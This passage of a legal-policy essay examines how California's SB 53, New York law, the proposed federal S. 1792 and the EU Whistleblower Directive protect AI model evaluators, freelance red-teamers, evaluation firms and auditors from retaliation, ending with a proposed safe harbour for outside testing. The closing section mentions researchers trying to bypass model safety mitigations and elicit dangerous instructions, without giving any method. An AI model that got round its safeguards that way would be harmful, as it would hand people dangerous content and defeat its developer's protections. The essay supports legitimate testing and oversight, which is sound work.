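A developer can silence an evaluator by contract without dismissing her. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from giving information to the recipients it lists. The public, which Kokotajlo wanted to warn, is not on that list, so a developer could still ask a departing evaluator not to criticise it in the press, provided the agreement left her free to go to the Attorney General. S. 1792 does not protect warnings to the public either. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting them when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent. They also want the bill to mention equity expressly, because courts have not settled whether a dismissed employee can recover unvested shares.

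Developers can also promise more than the law requires, and SB 53 makes some of those promises easier to enforce. A large developer's published framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and the company must comply with what it publishes. If the framework promises that evaluators will have two weeks with the final version of each model, or that nobody will suffer for reporting a failed test, breaking the promise violates the Act. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the violation, a hundred times the penalty for retaliation, and an employee who reported it would have protection. The same promise would be much harder to enforce if it appeared only in a staff handbook, so it is useful for evaluators to know which document contains it.

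This could offer modest role protection, since it might cover an evaluator whose managers cut her testing time before she had found anything. But only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, and the company chooses what to promise and can withdraw a promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

A dismissal at OpenAI shows that safety concerns can fall outside the special rules for catastrophic risk. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and cited her alleged sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

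These accounts conflict, and the timing alone is not enough to establish which is right. Child safety would rarely meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, so in a Californian court even an executive responsible for safety would probably have to show that she had reported a violation of law. If she showed that, and that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This kind of case is easier to analyse than Kong's because an accusation of discrimination is unrelated to the content of a safety report. The court would have to decide whether the company believed the accusation and whether it had dismissed other people for similar conduct.

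### The invented evaluator under each law

The evaluator in the running example found that a model passed 7 of 10 biological-risk tasks, and the company's framework required extra safeguards for any model that passed more than 5. Her employer in this example is a large frontier developer. The table shows how likely each of her actions is to count as a protected disclosure if she works in California, New York or an EU country, and how S. 1792 would treat it.

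| What she does | California | New York | S. 1792, if Congress passes it | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: files her test report | Arguable, as a danger | Arguable, as a danger | Probably not | Probably not |
| Day 7: objects at the release meeting | Likely | Likely | Likely | Doubtful |
| Day 20: writes to the board | Likely | Likely | Likely | Depends on the company's official channel |
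| Day 30: writes to a public authority | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes, if it is the designated authority |

SB 53 makes the most difference to her test report. Under section 1102.5 alone, the report was weak because it recorded a score and nobody had yet broken a rule. Section 1107.1 lets her argue that the score itself is evidence of a danger. The company would reply that an unreleased model with safeguards still to come endangers nobody, but the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. A bare number may not be enough, so her position is much better if she explains in the report why a score of 7 matters and compares it with what people can do without the model.

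In New York she could make a similar argument without the 50-person threshold, and the company could not object that testing was her job. She would still have to show how the danger came from the company's activity and not just from a property of its product. S. 1792 probably would not protect her report, because the company has not yet had time to respond badly. The EU's Directive is also unlikely to help, since a high score is not a breach of the AI Act and she reported through the ordinary route.

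Her objection on day 7 gives her a stronger claim to protection almost everywhere because she is now criticising a plan. In California, the company might argue that it had not violated its framework because the release had not happened. But the framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, so a decision that ignored her result could already be a breach. Section 1107.1 also protects reports of danger, so the exact date of the violation matters less. New York expressly protects objections. Under S. 1792, the planned release without safeguards is the failure to respond, although the company could argue that discussing her result at the meeting was an appropriate response. In the EU, she could argue that a breach was very likely to occur, but a remark at a meeting may not count as a report through the official channel.

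The directors have authority over her, so California and New York should both accept the board as a recipient of her report. S. 1792 probably would too. An EU court would look at whether the company's procedure allowed reports to the board.

The letter to California's Attorney General is the safest disclosure under SB 53, which names him as a recipient. A letter to New York's Attorney General should also be protected under that state's law, because the office is a public body and the evaluator has already told her employer about the problem. S. 1792 protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which should include state attorneys general, but Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name them. In the EU, the evaluator would write to her country's designated authority or to the EU's AI Office.

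The company dismisses her on day 45. In the United States, her letter to the Attorney General still does not help her if nobody involved in the dismissal knew about it. In the EU, the company would have to give good reasons for the dismissal even if the letter were her only protected report, though proof that nobody knew about it would greatly help the company's case. In California, she could ask immediately for an order restoring her job. The company could no longer safely argue that it dismissed her for the test report, because a court might decide that section 1107.1 protects the report.

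California's protection for danger reports matters when a company loosens its own framework. Suppose that on day 10 the company raises the limit in its framework from 5 tasks to 8 and publishes its reasons. A score of 7 no longer triggers the extra safeguards, so releasing the model may not breach the framework. An employee who relied only on section 1102.5 would lose most of her case, because the later letters would describe a release that the company's rules now allowed. The evaluator could still argue under section 1107.1 that the model was as dangerous as it was on day 0. She could make the same argument in New York, and under S. 1792 she could argue that raising the limit was not an appropriate response to the danger.

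Suppose instead that the model could help someone poison 20 people but not 51. With the framework changed, she would probably have no claim in California and would struggle to make one in the EU. New York law would still protect her if the danger was substantial and specific.

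## Contractors, outside evaluators and hired auditors

California protects an employee who tests models for a frontier developer, but a freelancer who runs the same tests may have no claim. Because most American whistleblower laws cover only employees, a court can dismiss the freelancer's case without considering what she reported or whether reporting it was her job.

Outside evaluators can therefore lose a retaliation claim even where the job-duties exclusion does not apply. A developer can hire a freelancer or a firm that uses its own staff. The freelancer, the firm's employee and the firm itself can all face retaliation for the same unwelcome result, but they have different claims against different parties.

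### Freelance red-teamers

Suppose the evaluator is a freelancer on a one-year contract. After she writes to the Attorney General, the developer cancels the contract, closes the account she used to test the model and warns other developers against hiring her. It also threatens to sue her for breach of confidentiality.

The federal trade-secret immunity should protect her letter against the threat even if she is not an employee, because it covers any "individual". It will not restore her contract. She also cannot sue for wrongful discharge under judge-made law, because a California appeal court held in *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997) that an independent contractor cannot bring that claim.

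An outside evaluator's best argument in California is that she was legally an employee. Section 2775 of the state's Labor Code presumes that anyone paid for work is an employee unless the company proves that she was free from its control, that her work was outside the usual course of its business, and that she ran an independent business doing that kind of work. A developer whose published framework promises to test its models would have difficulty showing that testing is outside its usual business. But the code has many exceptions, including some for professional services and for dealings between businesses, and where one applies, courts use an older test that is more favorable to companies. The dispute over her status could take a year to resolve before a court considered her retaliation claim.

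New York's section 740 avoids most of that argument by covering independent contractors who are natural persons, do work that furthers the employer's business and are not employers themselves. A freelancer qualifies, but she might lose her protection if she hires an assistant and so becomes an employer.

British law protects "workers", a wider group than employees. Under section 43K of the Employment Rights Act, the term also covers people supplied by an agency or another third party, if they did not largely set their own terms of engagement. In 2018 Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, ended the contract of Alison McDermott, a human-resources consultant, soon after she had investigated the culture of its human-resources department. She claimed retaliation, but an employment tribunal found that her report was not the reason her contract ended, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal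 left that finding in place in *McDermott v Sellafield* (2023).

A consultant in McDermott's position has one advantage over Ling Kong, the bank auditor. The principal-reason test applies only to employees, so other workers who lose a contract can rely on the easier material-influence test. McDermott still lost, which suggests that proving why she lost a contract can be as hard for a consultant as proving her status.

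### How contractors lost their place in SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In June 2025 an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom also recommended covering contractors and other third parties. Amendments between 2 and 5 September then limited the new protection to employees responsible for critical safety risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

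Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He said that if too many people could claim protection, more would use it unfairly. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, argued that the broadest definition best protects both whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that the bill had been "winnowed down" to certain people in certain parts of a company. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

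The concern about trade secrets is a poor reason to leave out contractors. A contractor protected on the same terms as employees would have had no right to give the company's secrets to a newspaper, and SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public-records law. Gandhi's point about numbers is stronger, because contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. But the final law already protects reports of danger only when they come from people responsible for handling critical safety risks, and the legislature could have applied that limit to contractors too.

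Other safety laws protect more people than SB 53. The newspaper compared it with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that all of the federal laws cover contractors. California's health-care law protects contractors and patients.

LawAI finds that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers when they make reports or take part in government investigations. The lack of protection in investigations is especially odd, because the firm that tested a model would be an obvious witness if the Attorney General wanted to know whether the developer had followed its framework, and that firm could lose a client by answering. SB 53 also relies on such firms. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

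### Employees of an evaluation firm

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator works for a California testing firm that has the developer as a client. She tells the Attorney General that the developer is about to violate its own framework. The developer demands that the firm take her off the project, and the firm dismisses her.

Section 1102.5 applies to her because she is an employee, and it does not require her own employer to be the one breaking the law, so she can sue the firm. Even if the firm only wanted to keep its client, her report contributed to the dismissal because the client was angry about it. The firm may therefore have to choose between losing the client and paying her damages.

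The developer would be harder to hold liable. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation by her employer and people acting on its behalf, so she would have to persuade a court that the developer jointly employed her. She could also sue the developer for interfering with her job. But if her employment is at will, California courts would require her to show that the developer did something independently wrongful, and threatening to end a contract it is free to end may not be enough. Section 1107.1 does not help her, because she does not work for a frontier developer. If she had reported a danger that broke no law, she would probably have no statutory claim in California against either company.

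It also matters whom an outside tester tells first. She would naturally report a bad score to the client's safety team, but nobody on that team is her superior or colleague. She should send the same report to a manager at her own firm, a recipient listed in section 1102.5.

The leading federal precedent is *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson (no connection to the paint salesman in the *PPG* case) and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that ran the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, as is common with mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson complained that the funds' expenses were overstated, and Zang raised concerns about a draft SEC filing. Both said their employers retaliated.

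The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits a public company, or any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, from retaliating against "an employee". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protects a contractor's own employees, rejecting the employers' argument that it covers only employees of the public company. A contractor normally has power only over its own staff, so under the employers' reading the ban on retaliation by contractors would have had very little effect.

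The majority also relied on Congress's reason for passing the Act. Enron's outside accountants, Arthur Andersen, had been deeply involved in the fraud that prompted it, and Congress had heard that people at both companies were discouraged when they tried to report the fraud. A law that left out the staff of outside accountants and lawyers would not have protected many of the people best placed to notice the next fraud. The Labor Department's review board had reached the same conclusion in *Spinner v. David Landau & Associates* (2012), a case about an auditor whose firm had assigned him to a listed property company.

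Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the majority's reading could let a babysitter bring a federal claim against a parent who works for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and suggested that the Act might apply only to work a contractor does for a public company, but did not decide where the limit lies. An evaluation firm testing a listed developer's model should fall well within any sensible limit.

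Subject matter is a bigger obstacle for AI testers, because a result such as 7 out of 10 on a biological-risk test is not fraud. An outside tester would have a much stronger claim if she reported that a publicly traded developer had given investors false test results. The SEC's restrictions on awards to hired auditors do not affect this protection.

### Would S. 1792 reach a firm or its staff?

S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill before the U.S. Congress, covers current and former independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, so a freelance red-teamer could sue the developer that paid her. The bill also forbids blacklisting and discrimination in the conditions of a contractor's work, so she should be protected if the developer closes her account or warns other developers about her.

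The testing firm's employee could sue the firm, because it pays her. If she sued the developer, it could object that it pays the firm and has never paid her. Her best reply, drawing on *Lawson*, would be that the developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and that the bill bars employers from "directly or indirectly" discriminating against "a covered individual" without requiring that individual to be on their payroll. This is a respectable argument, but the definition of an employer seems to be written for direct working relationships, and a court could not easily order a developer to reinstate someone it never employed.

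Another problem is that the bill protects internal reports only if they go to supervisors or other people who work for her own employer. A warning to the developer's safety team would not clearly be protected, although that team is best placed to delay the release. Congress could fix this by adding the employer's clients to the list of permitted recipients.

The firm itself probably has no claim. The bill refers to an "individual or entity" when it defines employers but uses only "individual" for the people it protects. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant only human beings. The bill's remedies, such as reinstatement with seniority and double back pay, also suit a person. A firm could still argue that "independent contractor" often describes a company.

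### The evaluation firm as a business

A developer can punish an outside firm without dismissing anyone, by cancelling its contract, declining to renew it, or giving the firm less time with the next model. It can also withdraw access to a model the firm is still testing, which stops the work at once.

In the United States, an evaluation firm usually has only the rights it negotiated. If the contract lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, the developer can cancel over findings it dislikes and owe nothing. If the firm publishes those findings, the developer can sue it for breach of confidentiality. The trade-secret immunity protects an "individual", so it is less certain to cover a firm. An evaluation firm could ask for a contract that guarantees access until a test is finished, allows reports to public authorities and requires a reason for cancellation, but a firm with few clients has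 little power to insist.

The firm has more protection when its client is a government, because the First Amendment restricts governments but not private developers. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a waste haulier said that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must also weigh the government's interests as a customer.

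The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is much broader. Article 4 covers self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. LawAI regards the lack of this protection in SB 53 as an important omission, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Article 4 also protects legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is connected with through work.

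If a tester reports a developer to the authorities for breaking the AI Act, and the developer retaliates by cancelling her firm's contract, both the tester and the firm are protected. Article 19 of the Directive lists early termination of a contract for services as a form of retaliation. A refusal to renew is less clear, because the list mentions non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts, though the list is not exhaustive. The firm cannot itself be the whistleblower, because the Directive defines a reporting person as a natural person, so it is protected only if someone connected with it makes the report.

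The table assumes that the report's subject and recipient qualify for protection under the law in question.

| Who is harmed | Typical retaliation | California | S. 1792, if Congress passes it | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance red-teamer | Cancelled contract, blacklisting | A claim only if a court treats her as an employee | A claim against the developer | Protected |
| Evaluation firm's employee | Removal from the project, dismissal | A claim against her firm | A claim against her firm; doubtful against the developer | Protected |
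| The firm | Cancelled contract, lost model access | Whatever its contract provides | Probably none | Protected if someone connected with it reports |

### The federal contractors' bill

American law may soon directly protect some firms that work for the government. Two existing statutes already protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report gross waste, legal violations connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (National Law Review, *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, 2026). These laws could matter to AI evaluators because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Staff of a developer with a federal contract may already be protected if they report such a danger, even if it doesn't meet SB 53's threshold. Employees of an evaluation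 firm could have the same protection if the firm counts as a subcontractor, but that is doubtful when the model it tests is also sold to everyone else.

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, S. 4631, would replace the word "employee" in both statutes with "protected individual". In the Senate's text, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), the new term includes the contractor or subcontractor itself, its current and former employees, and people who provide personal services under contract. An evaluation firm with a federal contract could then object to a reprisal against the business. The bill would also:

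- protect anyone who refuses an order to break a law related to the contract
- deny federal officials any authority to ask a contractor to retaliate
- stop contracts and arbitration agreements from waiving these rights.

The Senate passed S. 4631 on 21 May 2026. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026). FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that only the Senate version covers contractors in the intelligence community.

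When the House returned to the Senate's bill, S. 4631, on 30 November, Representative Glenn Grothman said the housing department's inspector general had found that gaps in protection discouraged contractors from coming forward (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). The House passed the bill with amendments on 2 December, so it has to go back to the Senate (Bureaucracy Times, *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote*, 2026). The bill will lapse if the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in January 2027.

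Whether the law protects the firm or only its staff matters under Executive Order 14438, signed on 20 November 2026. The order directs federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or an agency considers privileged. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of firms that do not comply. The National Law Review points out that the order does not displace the whistleblower statutes. A tester who writes to a congressional committee about a danger therefore keeps her protection, but her firm could lose its contract if it answers the same committee's questions without following the order.

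### Auditors who must be independent

Laws that require outside audits usually require the auditor to be independent. These independence rules mostly restrict the auditor, for example by forbidding her to own shares in the client or sell it other services. A client can follow all of them and still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

Under Article 38 of the EU's 2006 Audit Directive, a company may dismiss its statutory auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures is not one. This rule protects an audit firm's role. American law relies more on publicity. A listed company that changes its auditor must disclose recent disagreements with the old one and ask it to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. The company can still dismiss the auditor, but it cannot easily hide a disagreement from investors.

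The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Article 37 bars auditors from earning fees that depend on the result, and bars platforms from hampering the audit or unduly influencing it. It also requires platforms to give auditors the data they need. It does not require a platform to keep an auditor who criticised it the year before.

California has twice considered requiring audits of AI developers. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that requirement among the provisions removed to satisfy opponents. The final law instead requires developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. If a developer stops using a firm that criticized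 it, its next report may show less outside testing, but the law does not require it to explain why.

Two other Californian bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, take different approaches. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. This would help the state deal with bad auditors, but it would not by itself stop a developer from dropping an auditor who does the job well. SB 813, also in its 2025 form, would let approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have a defence in lawsuits over harm. That could increase the pressure on auditors, because a developer that needed the certificate for its defence would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

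An AI audit law could easily copy the financial rules. It could forbid developers from replacing an auditor because of a finding, and require them to tell the regulator whenever an audit ends early. The auditor could then send the regulator its own account of what happened.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedding could partly solve the access problem, since an evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff may see a model earlier and notice if someone drops a test. But she also depends on the developer for her building pass and computer account, and on the goodwill of its staff.

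A pledge of this kind does not give the evaluator a legal claim. It would be stronger in a developer's published safety framework, which the Attorney General can enforce. The evaluator's contract could add protection by specifying who may remove her and for what reasons. She would be better protected if her own organisation chose her, paid her and had sole power to withdraw her than if the developer could end her access.

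The more closely a developer directs an embedded evaluator's daily work, the stronger her argument that she is the developer's employee and can use California's whistleblower laws. But the same facts would make her look less independent. A statute that protected embedded evaluators whatever their employment status would remove the conflict between legal protection and apparent independence.

### A safe harbour for outside testing

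Some outside testers have no contract with the developer, such as a university researcher who opens an ordinary account and tries to make a public model give dangerous instructions. Whistleblower law rarely helps her, because she does not work for the company and her main risk comes from running the test rather than from any report she makes.

Developers' terms of use create much of this risk. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, forbade users to bypass its safety mitigations, which is what red-teamers try to do. Such terms are meant to stop criminals from doing harm this way, but a company can also use them to close the account of a researcher who embarrasses it, or to threaten her with a lawsuit.

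*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still close their accounts halfway through a test, and a lawsuit over published results could bankrupt a researcher whose account is still open.

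Voluntary promises offer limited protection because the company decides what counts as good faith, can change its terms, and cannot excuse anyone from criminal law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent civil lawsuits, and it may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, because such a test has little to do with security.

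A statutory safe harbour would be more dependable, but it would need conditions. It could require testers to use their own accounts, stop once they had shown the problem, and keep dangerous instructions out of their published results. A researcher who got a model to describe how to make a pathogen would have to tell the developer and the authorities without publishing the instructions. A hired firm would still be exposed, because the developer could comply fully with the safe harbour and decline to hire the firm again.
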